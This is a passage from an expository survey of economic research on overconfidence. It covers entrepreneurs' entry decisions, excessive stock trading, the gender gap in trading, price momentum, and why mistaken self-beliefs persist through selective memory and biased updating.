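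- Cédric Gutierrez, Thomas Åstebro and Tomasz Obloj (2020) studied entry decisions in experiments. They found that people were drawn to unknown odds when the result depended on their own skill and avoided them otherwise. This favours an attitude to ambiguity, and it means that the gap between skill and luck rounds in the entry game may overstate overconfidence.

Like the survey of American owners, the Chinese and Dutch studies have the weakness of including only people whose firms were still running. Those who minded losses most may have closed their firms early, and years of running a business may also teach people to mind losses less. To know whether owners' beliefs and tastes came before their businesses, researchers would have to measure them before anyone started a firm, and then follow those who failed as well as those who survived.

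### Does the founder's mistake harm anyone else?

The answer depends on how an extra firm affects the market. In Camerer and Lovallo's game, each entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10 that nobody else gained. In Cain and colleagues' first experiment, the organisers paid the same prizes whatever people chose, so crowding into the easy market only shifted winnings to people in the hard one.

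Real markets also include customers, who are missing from both games. An extra café takes business from the others and uses up money on rent and equipment, but it also gives customers more choice and may lower prices. A market can therefore have too many firms for the owners' good without having too many for society as a whole. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch pointed out another benefit in 2001. Most people tend to copy what has worked for others, while overconfident people act on their own information, and everyone else can learn from the result.

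Åstebro estimated that investing in all 1,091 inventions he studied would have returned 11.4% a year, more than safe bonds paid but less than investors in risky new companies usually earned. Most inventors lost money, and a few successes produced nearly all the gains. Discouraging optimists would have saved many of them from losses, but it might also have prevented some of those successes.

In Landier and Thesmar's model, lenders do not lose from founders' optimism because they know the true odds and set their terms to match. The founder bears the loss from her optimism, and short-term debt limits it by letting the lender stop a failing project. That protection is weaker when the money comes from friends and relatives, who may share her optimism and rarely charge enough interest to cover the risk.

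## Do investors trade too much because they overrate their information?

For every share one investor buys, another investor sells one. If the buyer expects the share to do better than its price implies and the seller expects it to do worse, one of them is wrong. Many economists think overprecision explains much of this trading, because people who are too sure of their own information will trade on it even against someone equally well informed. There is strong evidence that small investors trade more than is good for them, but thinner evidence about what they believe.

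### How being too sure leads to trading

Suppose Uma's research suggests that a share is worth $110, and Victor's suggests $94. If their research is equally good and they tell each other what they found, both should settle on the midpoint, $102, and neither has a reason to trade.

Now suppose each gives their own research a weight of three quarters. Uma values the share at $106 (0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 94) and Victor values it at $98. If he sells it to her for $102, each expects to gain $4. On average neither gains anything, and if each pays a $3 commission, each loses $3. With w as the weight that people give their own estimate, and a and b as the two estimates, the gap between their valuations is:

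(2w − 1) · (a − b)

The gap is zero when w is one half and grows as people become more confident. Overprecise investors should therefore trade more than others and earn less after costs.

Investors with correct beliefs also trade, for example to raise cash, reduce their taxes or restore their preferred mix of investments. But Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that private information alone gives such investors no reason to trade with one another, because each would take the other's willingness to trade as a warning.

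### The shares people bought did worse than the ones they sold

In 1999 Odean, in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, examined 10,000 customer accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Discount brokers leave customers to choose their own shares, so no salesperson was pushing these people to trade. Selling one share and buying another cost about 5.9% of the money involved, mostly in commissions. Different kinds of investor should therefore show different results:

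| Investor who switches shares to make money | Return on shares bought minus return on shares sold, before costs |
|---|---|
| Has good information and judges it correctly | At least 5.9 points |
| Has some information but is too sure of it | Above zero, but perhaps less than 5.9 points |
| Has no information but thinks she has | About zero |
| Misreads the information she has | Below zero |

Over the following year, the shares that customers bought returned 5.7% on average, 3.3 percentage points less than the 9.0% returned by the shares they sold. Odean recalculated this gap 1,000 times, each time replacing every share with a random one from a similar company, and almost none of the recalculations produced a result as poor.

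He also tried to leave out trades made for other reasons. He kept only cases in which a customer sold a whole holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought shares in a company no larger than the first. Someone who sells at a profit is not claiming a tax loss, and someone who buys again so soon probably did not need the cash. Selling the whole holding makes rebalancing unlikely, and the size limit excludes most moves to safer companies. The gap widened to −5.8 points.

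Overprecision alone cannot explain these figures. An investor who is too sure of worthless information is in effect choosing shares at random, so she should lose only her trading costs. Odean concludes that the customers were misreading useful information. He suspects that many misread past returns, since the shares they bought had beaten the market over the previous two years. That would fit the tendency to read too much into a short run of good results.

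The busiest tenth of customers made 58% of the purchases, but their gap was −2.7 points, compared with −4.3 points for everyone else. A few compulsive traders therefore did not produce the result. Frequent traders may choose shares slightly better, but they also hold them for shorter periods, so the years after their purchases and sales overlap more, which makes the two returns more alike.

### What frequent trading costs

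In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Before trading costs, households that traded often earned nearly the same as those that traded little, so their extra trades brought almost no gain to offset the costs. Barber and Odean attributed the trading to overconfidence.

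Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019) objected to that inference in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*. They modelled households that hold shares and bonds, have correct beliefs and sometimes suffer a sharp fall in income. Trading shares costs these households about $60 per trade plus a small percentage. Those that need to move money most often pay the most in trading costs and so keep less of their returns. The model reproduced the link between frequent trading and low net returns, and giving the households wrong beliefs did not improve the fit.

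The model leaves out switching from one company's shares to another's. When Bonaparte and colleagues tried to match Barber and Odean's original figures, which include switching, allowing for wrong beliefs improved the fit modestly. The objection is a good one about costs, since anyone who trades a lot will pay a lot, whatever she believes. It does less to explain the brokerage accounts Odean studied, because needing cash gives people no reason to replace their shares with worse ones.

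### Does the gender gap in trading show overconfidence?

Neither brokerage study measured beliefs, so in 2001 Barber and Odean used gender as a stand-in for overconfidence. Psychologists had reported that men were more overconfident than women in areas such as finance, so if overconfidence increases trading, men should trade more. In data on more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

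This inference holds only if men are more overconfident than women and no other difference between them affects trading. A UC Davis press release about the research, *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, reports that 62.5% of men and 47.8% of women in part of the sample described their investment experience as good or extensive. Men may have rated the same experience more highly than women did, or they may have had more experience.

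Bandiera, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Men are from Mars, and Women Too*, collected 90 comparisons of men's and women's confidence from 38 papers that measured confidence against performance on a real task. Both sexes were overconfident in 72% of the comparisons. Men were overconfident and women underconfident in only 18%, although 77% of the 342 economists the researchers surveyed thought the literature showed that pattern.

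The researchers could statistically combine the results of 39 of the comparisons. Men were more overconfident by 0.094 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.054, so the true gap could be zero. For a gap of 0.094 to explain the whole 45% difference in trading, one standard deviation of overconfidence would have to multiply trading about fiftyfold (1.45 to the power 1/0.094), assuming each extra unit of overconfidence raises trading by the same percentage. Even with a gap of 0.2, near the top of the plausible range, it would have to multiply trading more than sixfold.

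The gender gap in overconfidence could be larger among investors than the average across experiments, most of which used students. Bandiera and colleagues found that chance accounted for only about 23% of the variation between studies, and that the rest reflected real differences between settings. Some psychologists have found that men are especially overconfident at tasks seen as masculine, which may include picking shares. But an average from other settings cannot establish that the gap is larger among investors. The gender difference in trading is therefore weak evidence about why men trade more.

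Both sexes also lost by trading. Women's losses were nearly two thirds as large as men's, so even a complete explanation of the gender gap would leave most of the losses unexplained.

### Measuring investors' confidence and matching it with their trades

A better test is to measure each investor's confidence and then look at her trades. Markus Glaser and Martin Weber did this in 2007 with 215 customers of an online broker who had answered a questionnaire. Investors who thought they were better than others at investing (overplacement) traded more, but those who gave ranges that were too narrow (overprecision) did not. This is awkward for the theory, which predicts that overprecision should raise trading. The sample was small, though, and a few answers about ranges measure a person's overprecision only roughly.

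*Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity* (Grinblatt and Keloharju, 2009) is a much larger study that used official records from Finland. The Finnish army gives recruits a psychological test, usually at 19 or 20, that includes a score for self-confidence. The researchers predicted each man's score from his reasoning ability, later income, employment and similar facts, and treated the unpredicted part as overconfidence. Each extra point of overconfidence on the nine-point scale went with almost 4% more trades, often many years after the test. Overconfidence had no significant link with turnover, the share of a portfolio that an investor replaces each month.

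Two points on this scale are about one standard deviation, so a man one standard deviation more overconfident made about 8% more trades. That is far below the sixfold effect that overconfidence would need to explain the gender gap. An old test score measures a man's present confidence poorly, which would make the estimate too low, but probably not by that much.

The army score also mostly measures self-worth and reveals little about how sure a man is of his information. Some of the unexplained confidence may reflect real talents that the tests missed. If so, the more confident men should have made better trades. But their trades did not do significantly better than those of the least confident men, and in every group the shares men bought did worse on average, after costs, than the shares they sold.

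Grinblatt and Keloharju also examined sensation seeking, a taste for new, intense and risky experiences. They measured it by speeding convictions, which are a suitable measure because Finland sets many fines according to income. One businessman was fined €170,000 for driving at 80 km/h in a 40 km/h zone. In a sample of more than 90,000 shareholders, each ticket was associated with about 10% more trades. People who trade for the thrill may know that they will lose money on average, as Gita knew about the venture she enjoyed running.

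Men still traded much more than women after the researchers controlled for speeding tickets. Barber and Odean had dismissed the idea that men trade more for entertainment. They reasoned that people who trade for fun would use only a small part of their savings, but turnover hardly varied with the share of wealth people held in stocks. In an earlier draft of the Finnish study, Grinblatt and Keloharju (2006) called this dismissal premature because the evidence for it was so indirect.

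### Information or gambling?

*Taming the Bias Zoo* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared many motives for trading in the same investors. In September 2018 they surveyed more than 10,000 Chinese investors and matched the answers with records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The survey measured three forms of overconfidence: overplacement, giving too narrow a range for the market's return, and believing one has better information than other investors. It also covered gambling, sensation seeking, social influence, financial literacy and neglect of trading costs.

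The researchers did not rank the motives by how many people agreed with them, because a badly worded question can attract too much or too little agreement. They asked instead whether the people who reported a motive traded more than those who did not. When they analysed all the motives together, two stood out:

| Motive | Share of investors reporting it | Extra monthly turnover, at most | Extra fees per year |
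|---|---|---|---|
| Believes she has better information than others | 18% | 24 percentage points | 0.7% |
| Likes to gamble on shares | 37% | 21 percentage points | 0.6% |

Turnover varied widely, with a standard deviation of 123 percentage points a month, so these motives still leave most of the differences between investors unexplained. On its own, sensation seeking predicted trading, but the link mostly disappeared once the researchers included the other motives. Speeding tickets in the Finnish study may therefore partly reflect a taste for gambling, which that study did not measure separately.

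The result for information is the most direct evidence that a belief drives trading, and the belief is close to the one in Uma and Victor's example. It is still only a correlation, because an investor who trades constantly may tell herself, and report in a survey, that she must know something. An investor who has better information would also be right to trade more, so researchers need to compare her returns with other people's before calling the belief wrong.

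The gambling motive could be a taste or a mistake. Liu and colleagues asked one question about hoping to get rich quickly by picking a few "blockbuster" shares, and another about accepting small losses for a small chance of a big gain. Only the second question makes clear that big gains are rare, and the first predicted trading much better. People who agreed with the first may have overlooked how rare blockbusters are, in which case they resemble the racetrack bettors who overrate outsiders.

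Ignorance of costs did not explain the excessive trading. Almost 70% of investors underestimated the fees on a typical trade, but they traded no more than the others. The researchers also showed a random half of the respondents a message, with pictures, about how frequent trading lowers returns, and it made no difference to their turnover. One would expect this of people who think their information will more than cover the fees, but also of people who enjoy gambling.

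### Trading on a phone

Many brokers no longer charge commissions, and their customers can trade on a phone. Commissions of more than $4 each would have stopped Uma and Victor's trade. Without commissions, even a slight disagreement is enough to cause a trade, so the same degree of overprecision should now produce more trades, at a lower cost per trade.

In a 2022 study, Brad Barber, Xing Huang, Terrance Odean and Christopher Schwarz examined customers of Robinhood, an American trading app. The shares these customers bought most heavily on a given day trailed a comparable benchmark by 4.7% on average over the next 20 trading days. Poor choices can therefore cost people a lot even when trading is nominally free.

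The researchers explain the purchases mainly by attention. When the app broke down, trading fell most in the shares that were getting the most attention. The researchers attribute part of the pattern to the app's design. A customer who buys a share because it appears on a list of the day's biggest movers must think it is worth buying, but she doesn't have to think she knows more than other people. Bad returns on an app are therefore no better a measure of overprecision than bad returns at a discount broker.

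### From overconfident investors to share prices

Overconfidence might affect prices as well as trading. Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam proposed in 1998 that it could produce both momentum and long-term reversal in share prices, according to DellaVigna.

Suppose a share trades at $100, and the investors who set its price do private research that points to a value of $120. The research is as reliable as what they knew before, so the price should rise to the midpoint, $110.

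1. The investors are overprecise and give their research a weight of three quarters. The price rises to $115.
2. More news arrives that is too vague to be worth anything. Half the time it seems to support them. They take this as proof of their skill, raise the weight to 90%, and push the price to $118. The other half of the time it seems to contradict them. They blame bad luck and change nothing, so the price stays at $115. On average it is now $116.50.
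3. The company publishes accounts that reveal what the share is worth. In cases like this the answer averages $110, so the price falls by $6.50 on average.

Bad news would produce the opposite path. The rise from $115 to $116.50 is momentum, and the fall to $110 is reversal. Momentum depends on the second step, in which investors credit successes to themselves and failures to luck. If their overprecision stayed constant, the price would jump too far at once and then reverse, without momentum.

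Other models predict the same path without anyone overrating private information:

| Account | Why a rise continues | Why it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam | Investors grow more confident when news seems to agree with them | Public information shows that they overshot |
| Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny | Investors at first expect good news to reverse, so they react too little | After a run of good news they see a trend that is not there |
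| Hong and Stein (1999) | News spreads slowly from one investor to the next | Others buy simply because the price is rising, and push it too high |
| Grinblatt and Han (2005) | Owners sell quickly to lock in gains, which holds the price down for a time | Not explained |

The last explanation is based on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. Investors may do this because they dislike admitting losses, so they need not be misjudging what a share is worth.

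Researchers have had trouble separating these accounts using prices. Michael Cooper, Roberto Gutierrez and Allaudeen Hameed reported in 2004 that a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers earned 0.93% a month after periods when the whole market had risen, and lost 0.37% a month after periods when it had fallen. This pattern fits the overconfidence account, because most investors own shares and may credit a rising market to their own skill. It also fits Hong and Stein's model if people become more willing to take risks as they grow richer, since more of them would then chase rising prices.

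## Why do wrong beliefs survive experience?

The truck drivers Hoffman and Burks studied still overestimated their mileage after 100 weeks on the job. Economists have good reasons to expect such errors to fade. An investor who overrates her information loses money and should notice. A company whose manager misjudges her own skill should lose business to better-run rivals, and people with a lot at stake should think more carefully. To explain why wrong beliefs last, researchers have studied what people remember, how they respond to news, how they explain poor results, and whether they gain something from a false belief.

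### Do people forget their bad results?

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied the managers of a chain of food and drink stores, who had ample opportunity to learn how good they were. Each quarter the company ranked them on profits, sales growth, an undercover shopper's rating and a senior manager's assessment. Every manager received the full ranking and discussed their own results with a superior. The median bonus was about 22% of a quarter's base salary.

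In late 2015 the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. 47% predicted a better fifth than they achieved and 17% a worse one. Benoît and Dubra showed that people who reason correctly can produce a pattern like this, so the researchers also used each manager's earlier results to work out their most likely fifth. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a better fifth than their record implied and 21% a worse one. Simpler versions of this comparison with more managers gave similar results.

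Experience did not improve managers' predictions. Those with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth 36% of the time, and longer-serving managers 35%. Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so competition did not remove them, and they were about as likely to stay.

The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, whose results they had seen about two months before, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Of the managers, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than the true one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. The managers who had done best remembered accurately. Those in the middle of the ranking mostly remembered doing better than they had, whereas ordinary forgetting would have made them err equally in both directions.

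Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to predict a better result than their record implied. An example shows how forgetting can keep a belief wrong for years. Suppose Wanda finishes in the top half of the ranking in half of all quarters. She remembers every good quarter but only half of the bad ones. If p is the true share of good quarters and m is the share of bad ones she remembers, the share of good quarters in her memory is:

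p / [p + m · (1 − p)] = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5) ≈ 67%

After ten more years, this figure would still be 67%. Wanda could correct it by counting every quarter she can't remember as a bad one, but only if she knew that she forgets selectively.

The store data do not show that the memories caused the predictions, because a manager who already thinks she is good may fill a gap in her memory with a flattering guess. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, offers better evidence on cause because he gave people the feedback himself, on a test of cognitive ability. Good feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while the effect of bad feedback faded. People recalled the feedback accurately straight afterwards, but a month later they remembered good news better than bad. Paying them for accurate beliefs reduced the distortion, so they could probably still recall some of the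 bad news.

In three studies of about 900 investors, Fernbach and Walters (2021) found that the investors remembered their past investments as better than they had been and were too confident about their future returns.

People may also remember selectively without wanting to deceive themselves. Conlon argues that this can happen just because they rehearse some memories more than others. If Wanda tells her friends about her good quarters but not her bad ones, she will remember the good ones better, even if she was only trying to be good company.

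If selective memory is why wrong beliefs survive, the way an employer gives feedback should matter. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, show that people who remember good results more often can end up behaving like people with fixed confidence in themselves, but they respond more to changes in feedback. If Wanda's employer reports her poor sales alongside her excellent service score, she should recall the poor sales more often and judge herself more accurately.

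### Do people give good news more weight than bad?

A person could also stay overconfident by reacting less to bad news when it arrives. Economists test this with an experiment that has three steps:

1. Participants take a test, usually of intelligence, and state the chance that they scored in the top half.
2. Each receives a message about whether she did, which is true more often than not. In some experiments it is true two thirds of the time.
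3. Participants state their chance again, and the researcher compares the change with Bayes' rule.

Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, sets out the usual equation for the comparison. The odds are the chance of being in the top half divided by the chance of not being there, and q is the chance that the message is true:

After good news: log(new odds) = d · log(old odds) + g · log[q / (1 − q)]

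After bad news: log(new odds) = d · log(old odds) − b · log[q / (1 − q)]

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has d, g and b all equal to 1. Someone whose g is larger than b gives good news more weight than bad.

Suppose Yara thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top half, so her odds are 1.5, and she gets messages about whether she is that are true two thirds of the time. Under Bayes' rule, good news doubles her odds and raises her estimate to 75%, while bad news halves them and lowers it to 43%. One message of each kind should leave her at 60%. If she gives bad news only half its proper weight (b = 0.5), bad news alone lowers her estimate to 51%, and one message of each kind leaves her at 68%.

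If Yara is really in the bottom half, she will hear about two bad messages for every good one. She gives bad messages half weight, so two of them cancel one good one. On average, her estimated odds of being in the top half therefore never fall, however many messages she receives. If she gave bad news even less weight, feedback would make her more and more sure that she was in the top half.

The best-known support for this idea comes from two experiments. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people information about how their intelligence and looks compared with other people's. Those who received good news followed Bayes' rule fairly closely, while those who received bad news responded erratically, took little account of the strength of the evidence, and wanted to avoid further information. In a neutral version of the task, whether the news was good or bad made no difference.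 Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that people gave good news about an intelligence test more weight than bad news, though they reacted too little to both. When some of the same people did the task for a robot's score instead of their own, both errors shrank.

Other researchers have found no such tilt, or the reverse. In Coutts (2018), *Good news and bad news are still news*, 326 participants at New York University estimated the chances of four events. Two depended on dice, one on historical temperatures and one on how their quiz score compared with others'. For some events, chosen at random, they could also win $80 if the event had happened. After each of three messages, they gave bad news more weight than good, for the dice as well as the quiz. Many did not change their answers at all.

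Participants treated news about their own quiz performance differently from news about somebody else's. Pride alone doesn't explain the distortion in their answers, because the same distortion appeared in a task about rolls of dice, which don't affect anyone's pride.

When only money is at stake, the evidence that people's beliefs tilt toward the outcome they want is weak. Coutts reports that Kai Barron found no tilt among people who could win £10 depending on which balls came out of an urn. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) also reports no tilt in how people responded to news about a desirable event unrelated to their abilities. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), however, participants were paid more if the computer had picked a particular one of two urns, and the probability they gave that urn rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. Other experiments could easily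 miss an effect that small.

Drobner lists nine economic experiments on how people respond to news about themselves. People gave more weight to good news in two, to bad news in two, and showed no clear bias in five. These mixed results mean that a general habit of ignoring bad news cannot be the main reason wrong beliefs persist. Zimmermann's experiment is one of the five because his participants' bias appeared only later, in what they remembered.

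People can also learn too slowly from good and bad news alike. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people grids of 100 black and white squares. The share of white squares was the chance that a project would succeed. Some grids appeared for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds. Participants then saw the result of a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time. With 70 white squares and a positive result from the more accurate test, the chance of success is about 90%. People who had time to count the squares were surer of their starting figure and moved too little when they saw the test result. Under Bayes' rule, how sure they were should not have affected their average answer here. Everyone saw the brief grids first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference. Still, someone with long experience in her job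 might react too little to news about it just because she feels sure, even if she has no wish to think well of herself.

### Can feedback make a wrong belief worse?

Results usually depend on several things. A shopkeeper's takings depend on her skill, her effort and how much customers respond to that effort. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed in 2018 that a person who is wrong about one of these can learn the wrong lesson about another, and that acting on that lesson makes things worse.

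Suppose Xenia runs a market stall. Her weekly takings are $500, which reflects her skill, plus $100 for each hour she spends preparing. The effort of x hours costs her the equivalent of 5x² dollars, so she does best to work one hour for every $10 that she thinks an hour brings in. If she knew the truth, she would work ten hours. But she is certain that her skill is worth $740. When her takings disappoint her, she concludes that preparation must be worth less than she thought. If she judges by the latest week alone, this happens:

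| Week | Hours | Expected takings | Actual takings | Her new estimate of what an hour brings in | Takings minus the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | $1,740 | $1,500 | $76 | $1,000 |
| Second | 7.6 | $1,318 | $1,260 | $68 | $971 |
| Third | 6.8 | $1,208 | $1,184 | $65 | $950 |
| Eventually | 6 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $60 | $920 |

Eventually Xenia's takings match her forecast exactly, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. If she had ignored the feedback and kept working ten hours, she would have gone on earning $1,000, and her estimate would have stopped at $76, which is closer to the truth. She does worse because she keeps adjusting her hours to suit a wrong conclusion.

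The weak point of this account is its assumption that she is certain of her skill. Her own records show that cutting her hours from 10 to 7.6 lowered her takings by $240, or $100 for each hour cut. If she had even a little doubt about her skill, she could work out the truth from those two weeks, at least if her takings did not also vary by chance.

Drobner and his co-authors tested the mechanism in a simulated job market, where either chance or relative performance determined people's earnings. Participants saw what they had earned, judged how much effort raised pay, and then decided how hard to work. Someone who wrongly thinks she ranks near the top and earns little has reason to conclude that pay depends on chance, and to stop trying. Overconfidence did change how hard people worked, by leading them to misjudge what effort was worth. This confirms that people shift the blame as the theory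 describes. It is less clear how long they would keep doing this in a real job, where colleagues might tell them otherwise.

Recent theory shows that a person can get stuck even without Xenia's certainty. In Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, the learner knows that her results follow this equation:

y = α + βx + luck

Here x is her action, such as hours of preparation, α is her skill and β is what each hour brings in. She is unsure of both α and β, and she uses Bayes' rule correctly. To separate them she has to see results at different values of x, just as Xenia would. Her information about β, measured by its precision, grows like this:

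new precision = old precision + κ · (today's x − average of past x)²

κ is a number a little below 1. As she becomes surer of herself, she changes her hours less, and the squared gap shrinks even faster than the gap does. The information runs out before she reaches the truth. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of ways of choosing x, the chance of ever learning α and β exactly is zero.

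Two stallholders with Xenia's true figures can settle on different wrong beliefs. One believes her skill is worth $660 and each hour of work $80. She works 8 hours and earns the $1,300 she expects. The other believes her skill is worth $260 and each hour $120. She works 12 hours and earns the $1,700 she expects. The first is overconfident and the second underconfident, but neither is ever surprised. They may have started with identical beliefs that diverged because of luck in their first few weeks.

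This explains why errors last but not why they tend towards overconfidence. If people start with beliefs that are right on average and then follow Bayes' rule, the overconfident and the underconfident will cancel out. The result also assumes that the learner does not change her hours just to see what happens. A stallholder who spent a month trying very different hours would learn much more, but she would earn less for a few weeks. Kaji and colleagues study people who plan ahead like this in a separate paper.

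### Is an overconfident belief worth having?

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people often keep a belief because it benefits them, usually without realising that this is why. The explanations above instead treat wrong beliefs as accidents. Bénabou and Tirole argue that hopeful beliefs are pleasant and help people persist with long projects, and that people who are convinced of their own talent find it easier to convince others.

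To see the second benefit, suppose Iris gives later rewards only half their weight. A project takes 6 units of effort on the day she does it and has a 50% chance of bringing her 20 units later. In advance, the project is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, so she plans to do it. On the day, it is worth only 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she doesn't start. If she thinks the chance is 70%, the project is worth 0.5 × 14 − 6 = 1 on the day, and she goes ahead. Her overestimation makes up for her present bias. But too much overestimation would harm her. If she added 40 percentage points to every chance, she would also start a project with the same effort and reward but a true chance of 25%, which brings only 5 units on average.

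Bénabou and Tirole describe several ways people protect such beliefs. They may avoid information, like those at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. They may explain warning signs away, or do difficult things partly to prove to themselves that all is well. A motive to think well of oneself could therefore explain the selective memory and the uneven reactions to news. But those errors can also have ordinary causes, so evidence of them does not establish a motive.

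A better test is to change how much a person gains from a belief while keeping her information the same. Drobner did this in two ways. In *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, participants took an intelligence test, and some were told that they would learn their true rank before the experiment ended. They gave good and bad news about equal weight. The others expected never to learn their rank, so they could enjoy a flattering belief for longer, and they gave good news more weight. In *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization*, the researchers persuaded some participants that such tests predict important things in life. These participants favoured good news more than the others did. If people were just bad at reasoning, neither change should have affected how they responded to news. Earlier experiments may have disagreed partly because their participants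 differed in how much they cared about the result and how soon they expected to learn the truth.

A motivated belief should also change direction depending on what is useful, whereas a built-in tendency to overrate oneself should appear everywhere. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which people about to compete became overconfident only when confidence gave them an advantage over their opponents. A student who would relax if she felt talented may gain from telling herself that her last exam was easy, which makes her underconfident. The store managers' memories fit this account too. They were most accurate, and least flattering, about a bonus that depended on all the stores in their area and so reflected less on any one manager.

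Education is another possible test, because better-educated people should make fewer plain errors. Bénabou and Tirole cite surveys in which overconfidence about inflation and unemployment was unrelated to education. They also cite experiments in which people who were good with numbers made fewer mistakes with neutral data but more with data on subjects such as gun control. These findings concern politics and the wider economy and may not apply to people's beliefs about their own ability.

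Paying people for accuracy gives less clear evidence. Payment reduced the bias in Zimmermann's experiment, as one would expect if people give up some accuracy for comfort, but it could also make careless people try harder. Payment did not significantly change the truck drivers' forecasts, which suggests that they either could not forecast better or preferred keeping their hopes to earning the $50 a week on offer.

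When people have a motive to hold a belief about themselves, more feedback may not correct it. In the experiment that raised the importance of the intelligence test, participants who received bad news tended to decide afterwards that doing well on such a test did not matter much.
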